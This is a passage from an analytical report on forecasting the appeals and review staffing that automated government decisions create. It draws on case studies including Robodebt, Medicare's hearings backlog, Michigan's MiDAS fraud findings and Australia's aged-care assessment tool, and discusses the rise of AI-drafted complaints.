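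A simple model helps explain why the contest rate changes. People are more likely to challenge a decision when the amount at stake, multiplied by their chance of winning, outweighs the expense, time and worry involved. The average debt in the Robodebt pilot was A$2,546. Someone who thinks they have a one in four chance of clearing such a debt would expect to gain about A$640 on average by challenging it. They may well pay the debt if the trouble of challenging it seems as bad as losing A$800, but challenge it if the trouble seems as bad as losing A$400. Few people do this calculation, but the model predicts the direction of most of the changes.

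People's beliefs about their chance of winning affect whether they appeal, as does the amount at stake. In appeals over special educational needs in England and Wales, families won or obtained a concession from the council in 99.2% of the cases that they did not withdraw in 2024-25. Rizzotti and Tomlinson suggest that this success rate encourages others to appeal. In 2016-17 there were 55,235 requests for an assessment and 4,277 appeals, or 7.7 appeals per hundred requests. By 2025-26 the rate was 18.1 per hundred. A forecast for 2025-26 based on the correct number of requests (162,702) and the 2016-17 rate would have been about 12,600 appeals, but there were 29,446.

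Rizzotti and Tomlinson attribute 56% of that growth to more requests and 44% to the higher appeal rate. They use logarithms, which turn a product into a sum, so that each factor has its own share of the change. An agency could use the same method to find out which assumption made a forecast wrong.

Clearer letters can raise or lower the rate of reviews and appeals. The nine people who withdrew their appeals in the pilot did so after somebody explained the decision, and a better letter might have made those appeals unnecessary. But a letter that plainly explains how to get a review will also bring requests from people who would not otherwise have known they could ask. These requests add to reviewers' work, but an agency should still want them, because the alternative is to limit that work by leaving people unaware of their options.

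Similarly, free advice can discourage people from pursuing hopeless cases or help them put together good ones. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) says that efforts to make complaints procedures easier to use and better known have increased complaints to British ombudsmen.

Publicity can prompt calls from people the agency hasn't written to. Glenn's office heard from many people who wrongly believed they had a Robodebt debt. One man looked at his online account only after he saw the news coverage, and found two letters whose deadline had passed. The number of people who call can therefore exceed the number of letters sent.

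Procedural rules also have a large effect on the number of appeals. Since 2013, most people challenging a benefit decision in Britain have had to ask for a mandatory reconsideration before they can appeal. Rizzotti and Tomlinson estimate that there would be at least three times as many PIP appeals if everyone who asked for a reconsideration could go directly to the tribunal. They call this an upper bound, since some of those people would presumably not appeal. The reconsideration stage doesn't reduce appeals mainly by settling disputes. The department now refuses a larger share of requests than in 2019-20, and over half of the people it refuses go no further. Some of them would have won on appeal, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that the decisions were right.

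### Challenges written with AI

Chatbots make it easier to challenge a decision. They can explain a letter, draft the grounds for an appeal and fill in much of the form. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) adds that a chatbot may offer to write a complaint for someone who had not thought of making one. The Dutch research organisation TNO observes in *When AI floods government services* that governments design services for an expected level of use, and that bureaucracy currently puts some people off. Contest rates from before 2023 were lower partly because writing the letter took more effort.

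The fullest figures come from Australia's Fair Work Commission. It mainly handles disputes between workers and employers, not challenges to public agencies, but its applicants face the same kind of paperwork. According to Dynamic Business, the commission received a little over 30,000 applications a year until about 2023, then 40,190 in 2023-24 and 44,075 in 2024-25. The commission's *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026) reports 44,039 applications in the first ten months of 2025-26.

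In *Exposure draft of the Commission's Guidance Note*, the commission's president, Hatcher (2026), attributes the growth mainly to generative AI, because many applications contain AI-generated language and the number of dismissal cases no longer follows the state of the labour market as it used to. He is probably right about the main cause. But he went a little too far when he called this "the only reasonable inference" in a speech reported in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, because the commission was still finishing its research on applicants' use of AI. It has also seen a large rise in people representing themselves, though this is what one would expect if chatbots were replacing lawyers.

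The commission also provides one forecast that can be compared with most of a year's results. APSCo Australia's *The impact of Generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*, written after Hatcher's March statement, mentions projections of 50,000 to 55,000 applications for 2025-26. At the pace of the first ten months, the year's total would be about 52,800. The projections match this well, but they were easy to make because much of the year had already passed. Predicting the increase in 2022 or 2023 would have been harder, and a forecaster who relied on the old link with the labour market would have missed it.

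There is less evidence from elsewhere. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that British judges see AI increasing the number and complexity of submissions. In England and Wales, applications for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, reached 2,630 in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in the whole of 2025. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, quote the minutes of a meeting at which the judge in charge said he suspected that people without lawyers were using AI to file claims. They are cautious about this explanation, and would expect a larger effect on complaints systems, which cost little or nothing to use.

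Six British ombudsman schemes considered between 16% and 42% more complaints in 2024-25 than two years earlier. Three of the six had noticed complainants using AI, but the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman lists this as one possible cause alongside strained public services and greater public awareness, and considers the causes poorly understood. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* (2026) reports a further rise of 33% in a year, spread across every service it covers. Such a widespread increase suggests a change in how people complain more than a failure in any one service, though tight council budgets could also produce it.

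Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 possible cases of such surges from 11 jurisdictions. One of them, according to RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood*, is a 55% rise in a year at German social courts. Because the collection consists of surges that public bodies or credible observers attribute to AI, it is good evidence that many people suspect AI is the cause, but weaker evidence of how much of each increase AI caused.

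Easier drafting with chatbots evidently doesn't raise the contest rate everywhere. For PIP, the share of decisions that claimants asked the department to reconsider fell from 41.9% to 32.4% between 2019-20 and 2025-26, as chatbots became common. The number of appeals fell by 8% even though applications rose by 9%. PIP claimants may use chatbots less than other people, or they may struggle most with medical evidence and the prospect of a hearing, where chatbots can help less.

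The four British ombudsmen with published figures upheld between 71% and 86% of complaints in 2024-25, which suggests that many of the additional challenges could also have merit. Those rates mostly cover cases that had passed an initial screening, so they don't rule out a growing number of weak complaints at intake, which still take time to read. Hatcher worries that chatbots give people unrealistic hopes, and he told the Victorian Bar of a claim drafted in under ten minutes from a partly invented story, with an estimate of A$15,000 to A$40,000 in compensation.

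More of the people who lose may also go on to court. The law firm HFW, in *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*, describes a knock-on effect from the Fair Work Commission to the federal courts, with Federal Court cases 128% above their three-year average. The numbers are small (just over 1,000 cases across two courts), but court cases are slow and expensive.

An agency planning now could run its forecast with last year's contest rate, 1.7 times that rate, and a still higher rate. The 1.7 multiplier is roughly the Fair Work Commission's growth over three years, and would raise a 5% rate to 8.5%. The agency could then replace these assumed rates with its own figures as complete batches of decisions come in. Governments may be tempted to lower the rate instead, and Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports that Schmitz,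 Hammond and Chan consider fees and other barriers a likely response.

### Duties to forecast

British departments already have to forecast some of this demand. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice impact test*, a mandatory part of the impact assessment for new policies and laws, requires officials to identify and quantify a proposal's effects on the justice system so that courts and tribunals can plan for them early. Under the accompanying *Justice Impact Test* guidance, officials should allow eight weeks for the ministry to consider a submission. The guidance also applies the Treasury's "polluter pays" rule, which makes a department responsible for the new burdens its policy places on other departments.

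A department that followed that rule strictly would have to fund the appeals resulting from any plan to issue many more adverse decisions. The saving from automation would then look smaller, and the estimate would be more accurate. However, the test concerns the justice system, so it leaves out calls to the agency and most of the work of internal review. It is also triggered by a new policy or law. An agency that runs an existing check on twenty times as many records may not consider this a new policy, and may never fill in the form. An estimate made only before launch will also go out of date if the contest rate changes as it did for special educational needs.

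In the Netherlands, the Council for the Judiciary advises on bills that affect the courts, including the extra work it expects from them. An advantage is that the estimate comes from the people who will have to hear the cases, rather than from a department with an interest in keeping it low. But the advice covers legislation, so it can miss an increase in volume under existing law.

Review bodies also forecast their own queues. According to Beyond the Vote's *Estimate memoranda* (2026), the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman told a parliamentary committee that its queue of over 3,300 cases would grow to more than 5,500 in 2026-27 unless it took action, with a wait of over a year for a caseworker. The Ombudsman described demand as outside its control. Such a body can extrapolate from past complaints, but it can't anticipate a new data-matching exercise unless the agency running the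 exercise shares its plans.

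## Working out how many reviewers are needed

An agency that has forecast its internal reviews can turn the forecast into a number of staff:

reviewers = cases per year × hours per case ÷ (working hours per year × target utilisation)

Working hours are the hours a reviewer can spend on cases after leave, training and meetings, and target utilisation is the share of those hours the agency plans to fill.

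Robodebt's pilot implied 15,660 internal reviews from a year's 783,000 interventions, or 62,640 if people contested four times as often. Suppose that each review takes four hours, that a reviewer has 1,400 hours a year for casework (about 30 hours a week for 47 weeks), and that the agency aims for 85% utilisation:

15,660 × 4 ÷ (1,400 × 0.85) = 52.6, or 53 reviewers

62,640 × 4 ÷ (1,400 × 0.85) = 210.6, or 211 reviewers

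The result is sensitive to the assumed hours and utilisation. At six hours per review, the department would need 79 or 316 people. These figures exclude the staff needed to answer telephone calls. At the pilot's rates, about 391,500 people would make contact, and answering them at 20 minutes each would occupy another 110 staff.

Hours per case is probably the easiest of these numbers to get wrong. An agency should use the average, which can be much higher than the time a typical case takes. If nine reviews in ten take two hours each and the tenth takes 22 hours because an employer won't send payslips, the average is four hours. A manager who watches a few ordinary cases and plans for two hours each will hire half the reviewers needed.

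Fixing the number of reviewers per decision could leave an agency with too few, although the rule would be simpler and a legislature might prefer it because outsiders can check it easily. The lower Robodebt forecast works out at one reviewer for every 14,800 interventions, and the higher one at one for every 3,700. An agency could comply with the first ratio and still receive four times as many reviews as its staff could handle. The ratio would also require more reviewers when an agency automatically approved more applications, although hardly anyone contests an approval.

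A rule based on expected hours of review would avoid both problems. But the agency supplies the estimates and has a reason to make them low. It should therefore publish its assumptions beside the actual figures, and recalculate the number of reviewers when the two diverge.

### Why waits grow before everyone is busy

The formula divides by a target utilisation because a team with exactly enough hours for its average workload will still build up a queue. The standard model of this is the M/M/k queue. The first M means that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, the second that the time each case takes varies at random in a particular way (mostly short cases and a few long ones), and k is the number of reviewers. In this model

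average wait before a review starts = P ÷ (k × μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases one reviewer decides per hour, λ is the number that arrive per hour, and P is the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy. The bottom of the fraction is the team's spare capacity. Going from 95% to 99% utilisation cuts it to a fifth, so the wait rises at least fivefold. At 100% there is none left, and the average wait has no upper limit.

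If no cases arrive on Monday, an idle reviewer can't use that time for the cases that arrive together on Thursday. A team with plenty of spare capacity catches up before the next bunch arrives, while a team with very little is usually still working through the last one.

Here are the average waits for cases that take four hours each, in working hours:

| Utilisation | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 53 reviewers |
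|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 23 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 76 | 24 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 396 | 131 | 7 |

At 30 hours of casework a week, 396 hours is about 13 weeks. Waits are much shorter with a large team, because its reviewers are unlikely to all be in the middle of a long case at once. On this model, an agency with 53 interchangeable reviewers could keep them busy 95% of the time and hardly anyone would wait.

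The case for 85% utilisation in a large team therefore has to rest on what the model leaves out. The model assumes arrivals are independent and the agency knows their average rate. A software fault breaks both assumptions, since thousands of people may contest the same error in the same month. Suppose a fault adds 3,000 reviews to the lower Robodebt forecast. When fully busy, the 53 reviewers can decide 18,550 cases a year, 2,890 more than the normal 15,660, so they would clear the extra cases in just over a year. With 48 reviewers, normal utilisation is 93% and the same surge would take more than two and a half years to clear. An agency could choose its target by deciding how big a surge it wants to absorb and how quickly.

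### Hiring, specialists and tribunals

The formula gives the number of trained reviewers at work, and an agency has to fund more posts than that. Suppose a fifth of reviewers leave each year, each vacancy takes four months to fill, and a new reviewer works at half speed for the first six months. Each departure then loses the agency seven months of a trained reviewer's output. The agency needs 60 posts to have the equivalent of 53 trained reviewers, and somewhat more if experienced staff do the training.

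Hiring too late does far more harm. Suppose an agency launches with 53 reviewers, finds that demand matches the higher forecast, and immediately advertises for the other 158. On the same assumptions about hiring and training, the backlog reaches about 14,700 before any new reviewers start and 22,900 by the time they are fully productive. The full team of 211 then has only modest spare capacity, so it takes another two years to clear the queue. People would face delays for almost three years, which the agency could have avoided by recruiting ten months earlier or holding back some of the decisions.

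Some cases need specialists, and a total for the whole team can hide a shortage of them. If 5% of the 15,660 reviews involve self-employed people with complicated accounts, that is 783 cases a year, enough to keep three specialists at about 75% utilisation. If one of them resigns, utilisation for the other two rises to 112% and their backlog keeps growing, even though the overall figure for the team has barely moved. The agency can reduce this risk by training some general reviewers to cover specialist cases.

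External appeals need a separate calculation because the agency can't lend its reviewers to a tribunal. The earlier forecast for Robodebt was roughly 5,100 to 20,400 external appeals. If each takes ten hours of work by tribunal members and their staff (another guess), the tribunal needs 43 to 172 more people. Hiring internal reviewers doesn't reduce this need much and could make it more urgent, since people whose reviews finish sooner can appeal sooner.

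### The Medicare hearings office

This happened in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Contractors process about 1.2 billion claims a year, mostly from hospitals, doctors and equipment suppliers. Sandy Coston, who ran two of these contractors, told a 2015 Senate Finance Committee hearing that about 95% of claims went through automatically, and that staff usually saw the medical records only if somebody appealed against a denial (*Creating a More Efficient and Level Playing Field*, 2016).

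An appeal goes to the contractor first, then to a second, independent contractor, and then to a judge at the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals. The office is in the same government department as the agency that runs Medicare, but it is separate from that agency and has its own budget. By law, the judge is supposed to decide within 90 days. Each judge works with a team of attorneys and support staff.

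A 2016 primer from HHS, the federal health department, gives the office's workload and capacity by fiscal year:

| Fiscal year | Appeals received | Annual capacity | Received as share of capacity | Appeals closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 117,068 | 65,000 | 180% | 61,528 |
| 2013 | 384,151 | 65,000 | 591% | 79,377 |
| 2014 | 474,063 | 72,000 | 658% | 87,337 |
| 2015 | 240,360 | 75,000 | 320% | 121,339 |

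The office received about 866,000 more appeals than it closed over these four years, which accounts for nearly all of the 884,017 pending at the end of fiscal 2015. That total includes 215,863 appeals that a settlement with hospitals had resolved but staff had not yet removed from the system. Without them, the backlog was about 668,000, or almost nine years of work at the office's stated capacity. The 2015 closures also include 42,483 appeals from the settlement. The office closed about 79,000 other appeals that year, roughly 10% fewer than it closed in 2014.

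The shortage was visible well before the worst years. In 2012 the office received nearly twice as many appeals as it could decide, and its capacity did not change in 2013. By February 2015 the average appeal took 572 days. GAO's *Medicare Fee-for-Service* (2016), an audit for Congress, found that judges issued 96% of their fiscal 2014 decisions after the 90-day limit. Senator Ron Wyden told the hearing about Stephen Lessler, who was 92 and had paid for a week of nursing home care himself. Lessler asked for an appeal hearing in December 2013, got one the following August, and died the day before the judge ruled in his favour.

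Nancy Griswold, the chief judge, told the committee that judges' teams decided an average of 472 appeals each in fiscal 2009 and 1,049 in fiscal 2014, excluding dismissals and cases sent back to a lower level. More attorneys and support staff, standard templates and training probably all helped, though these figures don't show whether the faster decisions were as good. Even at 1,049 a year per team, the office would have needed about 450 teams to decide the appeals it received in 2014. It had money for 65 teams early that year, and funding increases in 2014 and 2015 added 12, which raised its capacity to about 77,000 appeals a year by Griswold's figures.

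Counting dismissals would raise output to 1,505 per team and lower the number of teams needed to about 315. Griswold warned against planning on that figure because appellants had withdrawn an unusual number of cases that year. Either way, the office had a small fraction of the judges it needed, and no plausible gain in productivity would have made up the difference.

#### Where the appeals came from

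Expanded payment audits were probably the largest cause. Congress set up the Recovery Audit programme in 2006 and extended it nationwide from 2010. Its contractors look for improper payments that Medicare has already made and keep a percentage of what they recover. At one of Coston's companies, hospital and other inpatient appeals rose from about 23,000 in 2011 to 66,000 in 2013, while the share arising from these audits went from 7% to 63%. The audits therefore accounted for more than 90% of the growth at that company. GAO's finding that third-level appeals about inpatient stays rose from 12,938 to 275,791 between fiscal 2010 and 2014 is consistent with this.

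Griswold thought it impossible to name a single cause. Her office's traditional workload, which excluded the recovery audits, also grew by 543% between fiscal 2009 and 2014. More people were joining Medicare, and state health programmes were filing more appeals. Some suppliers also seem to have made a habit of appealing. Filing was free, and according to HHS, five appellants filed over 40% of the appeals in fiscal 2015.

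The audits were only partly automated, since contractors analysed data to find suspicious claims but people then read the medical records for many of them. Most of the appellants were businesses with billing departments and lawyers, which are much more likely to appeal than a parent who has lost Child Benefit. Medicare therefore provides good evidence of what happens when the number of adverse decisions rises much faster than the capacity to hear appeals, but little evidence of how often automated decisions are wrong or how many individuals would contest them.

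Medicare's experience is also good evidence against a fixed ratio of judges to decisions. Denied claims fell 4%, from 128 million in fiscal 2014 to 123 million in fiscal 2015, but appeals to the hearings office fell 49%. Part of the difference may come from the delay between a denial and a third-level appeal. Even so, with a fixed ratio, the planned number of judges would have been almost the same in both years.

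#### Hiring and clearing the queue

The second-level contractor coped much better. Thomas Naughton, an executive at MAXIMUS Federal Services, told the committee that the company's inpatient appeals had grown from 4,900 in February 2010 to 45,000 in February 2015. A backlog built up in spring 2013, and the company cleared it by that autumn. It increased its clinical staff for these appeals from fewer than 30 to over 140, bought new technology, and set up teams for particular kinds of case. Naughton had an interest in presenting the company favourably, but HHS confirms that the first two levels were meeting their deadlines in 2016. Denials that the second level upheld therefore reached the judges promptly, and the queue formed at the judges' level.

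Judges are harder to add than a contractor's clinical staff, partly because Congress has to fund them each year. In 2014 the hearings office had a budget of $82 million for 72,000 appeals, or about $1,140 per appeal. At that rate, hearing all 474,063 appeals would have cost about $540 million, more than six times the budget. Medicare's auditors recovered over $3 billion in 2013, but that money went back to Medicare and the hearings office could not draw on it. In his fiscal 2016 budget, the President proposed letting the office pay for audit appeals out of audit recoveries. This was sensible because funding for appeals would have grown along with the audits that caused them, but it required new legislation.

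The same budget included a request for 119 more judges' teams and 82 "Medicare magistrates", attorneys who would decide smaller claims. This would have raised annual capacity to about 278,000 appeals. The office expected the magistrates to decide 82,000 appeals for $27 million, compared with $52 million if judges decided them.

But if appeals had kept arriving at the 2015 rate, this expansion would have left room for only about 38,000 backlogged cases a year, and clearing 668,000 would have taken almost 18 years. The department was therefore also counting on settlements, filing fees and other measures to reduce the number of cases. Settlement conferences had resolved 4,245 appeals by May 2016, about as many as four teams decide in a year.

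The office received $107.4 million for fiscal 2016, which gave it capacity for about 85,000 appeals. For 2017 the administration requested $250 million, over half of which depended on new legislation, to add capacity for another 100,000 to 120,000 appeals. Congress eventually paid for many more judges, and the office had cleared most of the backlog by 2022, under a court order that hospitals had won.

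Hearings also take up the time of the organisation whose decision is under appeal. Naughton said that his company took part in fewer than 5% of inpatient hearings in 2014. Judges upheld its decisions in 66% of those hearings and in 37% of the others. The company may have chosen its strongest cases, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of taking part. An agency that wants to explain its decisions at the tribunal has to add the hours its staff spend on hearings to its staffing estimate.

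### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to claimants in October 2013. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the contract to build it was worth over $47 million, and around the same time the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked. The system compared claims with employers' records and, when it found a discrepancy, sent the claimant a questionnaire by post or through an online account. Anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 on paper, received a finding of intentional fraud. So did people who ticked certain answers, even if they also said they had not meant to mislead the agency. When an employer supplied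 no weekly figures, the agency spread the claimant's earnings evenly over the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual income.

Claimants had 30 days to contest the finding. After that, MiDAS could issue a demand for repayment with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, then intercept tax refunds. The agency could also garnish wages. Many people had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to check their online accounts.

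A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended a more cautious design in which the software would propose a decision, an examiner would review it, and a manager would have to approve any departure from the proposal. Examiners would have had an incentive to agree with the software, because disagreeing would have meant more work, but a person would at least have opened each file. The agency instead let MiDAS make many of the findings on its own, usually at night.

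*"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) quotes the state auditor's count of 60,324 fraud findings on 47,350 claims in the 18 months to March 2015. The auditor examined 60 of the findings, and 46 concerned claimants who had never answered the questionnaire. The agency had followed the official rules for contacting these people, but the auditor thought it should have tried again, which would have taken more staff time.

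The number of appeals waiting for a judge also grew, peaking at over 26,000 in April 2015, according to a graph in another of the auditor's reports described by the local television station FOX 17 (2016). This backlog had begun to grow in June 2013, before MiDAS opened, so the system can't be its only cause. On paper, claimants were well protected. They could challenge a decision in five successive stages, beginning with a redetermination by the agency and ending in the state courts, according to the federal appeals court's 2023 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*.

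The agency switched off automated fraud findings around August 2015. When the court ruled again in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* in 2021, it said the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had ordered this because staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The month after her order, the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system could not make such findings, and she disputed its reading of the rules.

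#### Re-examining the cases

Staff then had to go back over roughly 50,000 cases, and the results differ greatly between two groups:

| Group | Cases reviewed | Reversed or found not to be fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Decided entirely by MiDAS | 22,427 | over 93% |
| Flagged by MiDAS, with some staff involvement | 14,454 by May 2017 | 47.5% |

The figures for the first group come from the claimants' complaint, as repeated in a 2018 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. According to the complaint, the state auditor did the review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) also reports the 93% rate but attributes it to the state. The figures for the second group come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers about half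 of the 28,000 cases in that group.

The 93% describes only the fully automated findings, though people often apply it to everyone accused through MiDAS. Reviewers rejected about 75% of all the findings, automated or not, that they had re-examined by May 2017, which is still a very high error rate for fraud accusations.

The lower rate in the second group doesn't prove that staff involvement halved the errors, because the groups may have contained different kinds of case, and staff who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as the software. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in the second group. Reviewers needed a weekly breakdown from the employer to confirm a finding based on averaged wages, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said employers were often reluctant to provide one. Another 15% of the reversals came after staff reached the claimant and learned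 something new.

Both kinds of work would have been easier at the time. If examiners had spent one hour on each of the auditor's 60,324 findings before it took effect, the work would have occupied about 34 people, on the earlier assumptions about working hours and utilisation. Re-examining 50,000 old cases at four hours each takes 168 people a full year. The true times are unknown, but old cases are almost certainly slower, since people have moved and employers have lost records or closed. The agency had also laid off many of the people who knew how to do the work.

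*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency switched off the automated findings. Employing 34 examiners for the 22 months that MiDAS made these findings would have cost around $6 million, at $100,000 each a year. They would have been worth the money only if the agency had let them reject findings that its decision rules required.

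## Time and authority to change a decision

To correct a wrong decision, a reviewer needs the evidence, enough time to read it, the skill to see the error, and the legal power to replace the result. Staffing formulas count every trained reviewer as able to make corrections, but if an agency leaves out any of these, it pays the salary of a reviewer who can't.

Time is probably the easiest thing to take away without anyone noticing. Under the lower Robodebt forecast, the agency needed 53 reviewers at four hours per review. If four times as many reviews arrived and the agency hired nobody, those 53 people could keep up by cutting the time for each case to an hour. The backlog would stay level, and a manager who tracked only how many weeks of work were waiting would see no problem.

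### Reviewing without the evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with no income and no other grant. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), regulations of April 2022 required people to apply online, and software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases. In many cases the regulations treated the software's result as definitive. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, out of a target group of about 18.3 million. That fall is large enough to need explaining, but it doesn't measure the error rate, since some people may have become ineligible or stopped applying.

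The software treated any deposit into an applicant's bank account as a sign of income. Suppose a woman's cousin lends her R800 for a funeral, and the software counts the loan as income and refuses the grant. She could appeal, but only online, and if the appeal relies on the same bank record, the loan will be counted as income again. Hiring more staff to rerun the bank check would speed up her appeal without correcting the error. She needs a way to submit evidence that the money was a loan, and a person with the authority to accept it.

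The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those authorising the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order being appealed, so applicants may have gained little from the ruling so far.

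Access to evidence also matters in court. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) analysed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. In the resolved cases, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with no access succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of the gap, because lawyers tend to take cases they can prove. The coding probably widens it too, because Stewart counted borderline cases as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases.

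Stewart proposes letting people change one input and see whether the outcome changes, without seeing the program. An agency could give its reviewers the same tool. A South African official could remove the R800 loan, run the check again and learn within a minute whether it had caused the refusal.

### Legal power that never reached the software

In 2022 Australia's parliament gave Services Australia staff more discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payment. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the largely automated system to match, and it kept cancelling payments incorrectly for over two years. The law required someone to consider the person's circumstances, but the process had no step for doing so. According to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, quality checks also missed the problem throughout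 that period. Checkers who compare the software's output with its specification won't find this kind of error if the specification is out of date.

The opposite problem arises in aged care, where staff look at every case but the law doesn't let them replace the result.

### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

An older Australian who wants government-funded help at home is first assessed by a trained assessor, in person or by phone. About one in four never meet their assessor, according to Weisenberger's *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health* (2026). The assessor enters information about the person's health, mobility and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool, using one or more of 11 clinical questionnaires. One algorithm then sets the funding level, and another sets the priority category for the main programme, Support at Home. An official called an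 assessment delegate formally makes the decision.

Under instructions that took effect in November 2025, staff may override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool*, 2026). Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* notes that earlier guidance had promised assessors an override. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing learned the government had decided to remove it before the 2024-25 budget.

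The department's papers also include a review of 22,002 trial assessments from 2023 by the consultancy Taylor Fry. Taylor Fry considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would operate alongside people's funding decisions. It explicitly did not examine whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. The department later cited the same assessments when explaining the override limits to assessment organisations. The assessments are reasonable evidence for designing a classification, but they don't show that nobody needs the power to override it.

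#### Requests for review

People made 989 requests for review after the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024-25. Spread over seven months, that is about 141 a month, or ten times the earlier rate. Publicity and the launch of a new programme may explain part of the rise. Liao gives the outcomes of the 606 requests that the department had finalised by early June:

| Outcome | Requests |
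|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Withdrawn by the person | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they are known to have either changed or affirmed, but only 22% of all finalised requests led to a change. The difference is largely due to the 215 withdrawals. Some people may have withdrawn because a new assessment gave them a better result, while others may have given up or died. Until the department explains the withdrawals, neither percentage is a good estimate of how often the tool is wrong.

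The reported figures don't include how long the reviews took. The department had finalised an average of 87 requests a month, and 383 were still open. At that rate, clearing them would take about four and a half months. The true wait was probably shorter, because few requests can have been ready to decide in the first weeks, which would have lowered the average. But even three months is a long time for someone whose condition is getting worse.

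Reviewers evidently could change some results. But EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. Liao describes the same limit in the government's newer escalation route for complex cases, where assessors can change the information entered but the algorithm still sets the funding. An assessor who thinks a result is wrong can either record accurate answers and accept it, or adjust the answers until the tool produces the level she thinks is right. Adjusting the answers may help one client, but it would corrupt the data the department uses to improve the algorithm.

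#### The argument over an override

The government's main argument is consistency. Funding is limited, and the department says standard assessments share it equitably. This is a serious point, because two assessors can disagree about the same person, and overrides would bring back some of that variation. The department could limit the variation by requiring written reasons for each override and publishing how often assessors override the algorithm. Those records would also show which conditions the algorithm handles badly.

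The department has also attributed wrong results to the people entering the information. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Assessors' mistakes must explain some cases, but they are a poor explanation for the tool's repeated failure to treat motor neurone disease as urgent. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for people with the disease, which it would hardly have needed if better data entry could have solved the problem.

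Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, had collected over 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers have a financial interest in higher classifications, and an error rate can't be calculated from 150 examples alone. The Ombudsman's investigation didn't test the clinical results, so nobody outside the department can say how often the tool is wrong.

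The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) goes further than most critics and argues that the tool also serves to ration care. She considers complaints an insufficient remedy because they place the burden on people who may be frail or traumatised. Unlike a larger review team, an override at the assessment would help people who would never ask for a review.

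On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). On 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms should report in the first half of that year. In late November, a Senate committee was still calling for legislation (Yesil, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026).

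The wording of the test for changing a decision matters as much as having a way to seek a change. Chaney, whose own bill would allow an override of any high-risk automated decision, objects in The Medical Republic that the government's remedy covers only "clearly incorrect" results. Under that test, a reviewer who thinks a result is probably but not clearly wrong has to leave it in place.

Restoring the override would also take staff. As introduced, the Senate bill would give anyone assessed since November 2025 the right to a reassessment if they believe the algorithm was wrong. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25. If 5% of a similar number led to requests for reassessment, there would be 10,000 requests, ten times the number of review requests so far. People seeking reassessment would compete for assessors with new applicants. About 113,150 new applicants were already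 waiting in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

#### The planned disability assessment

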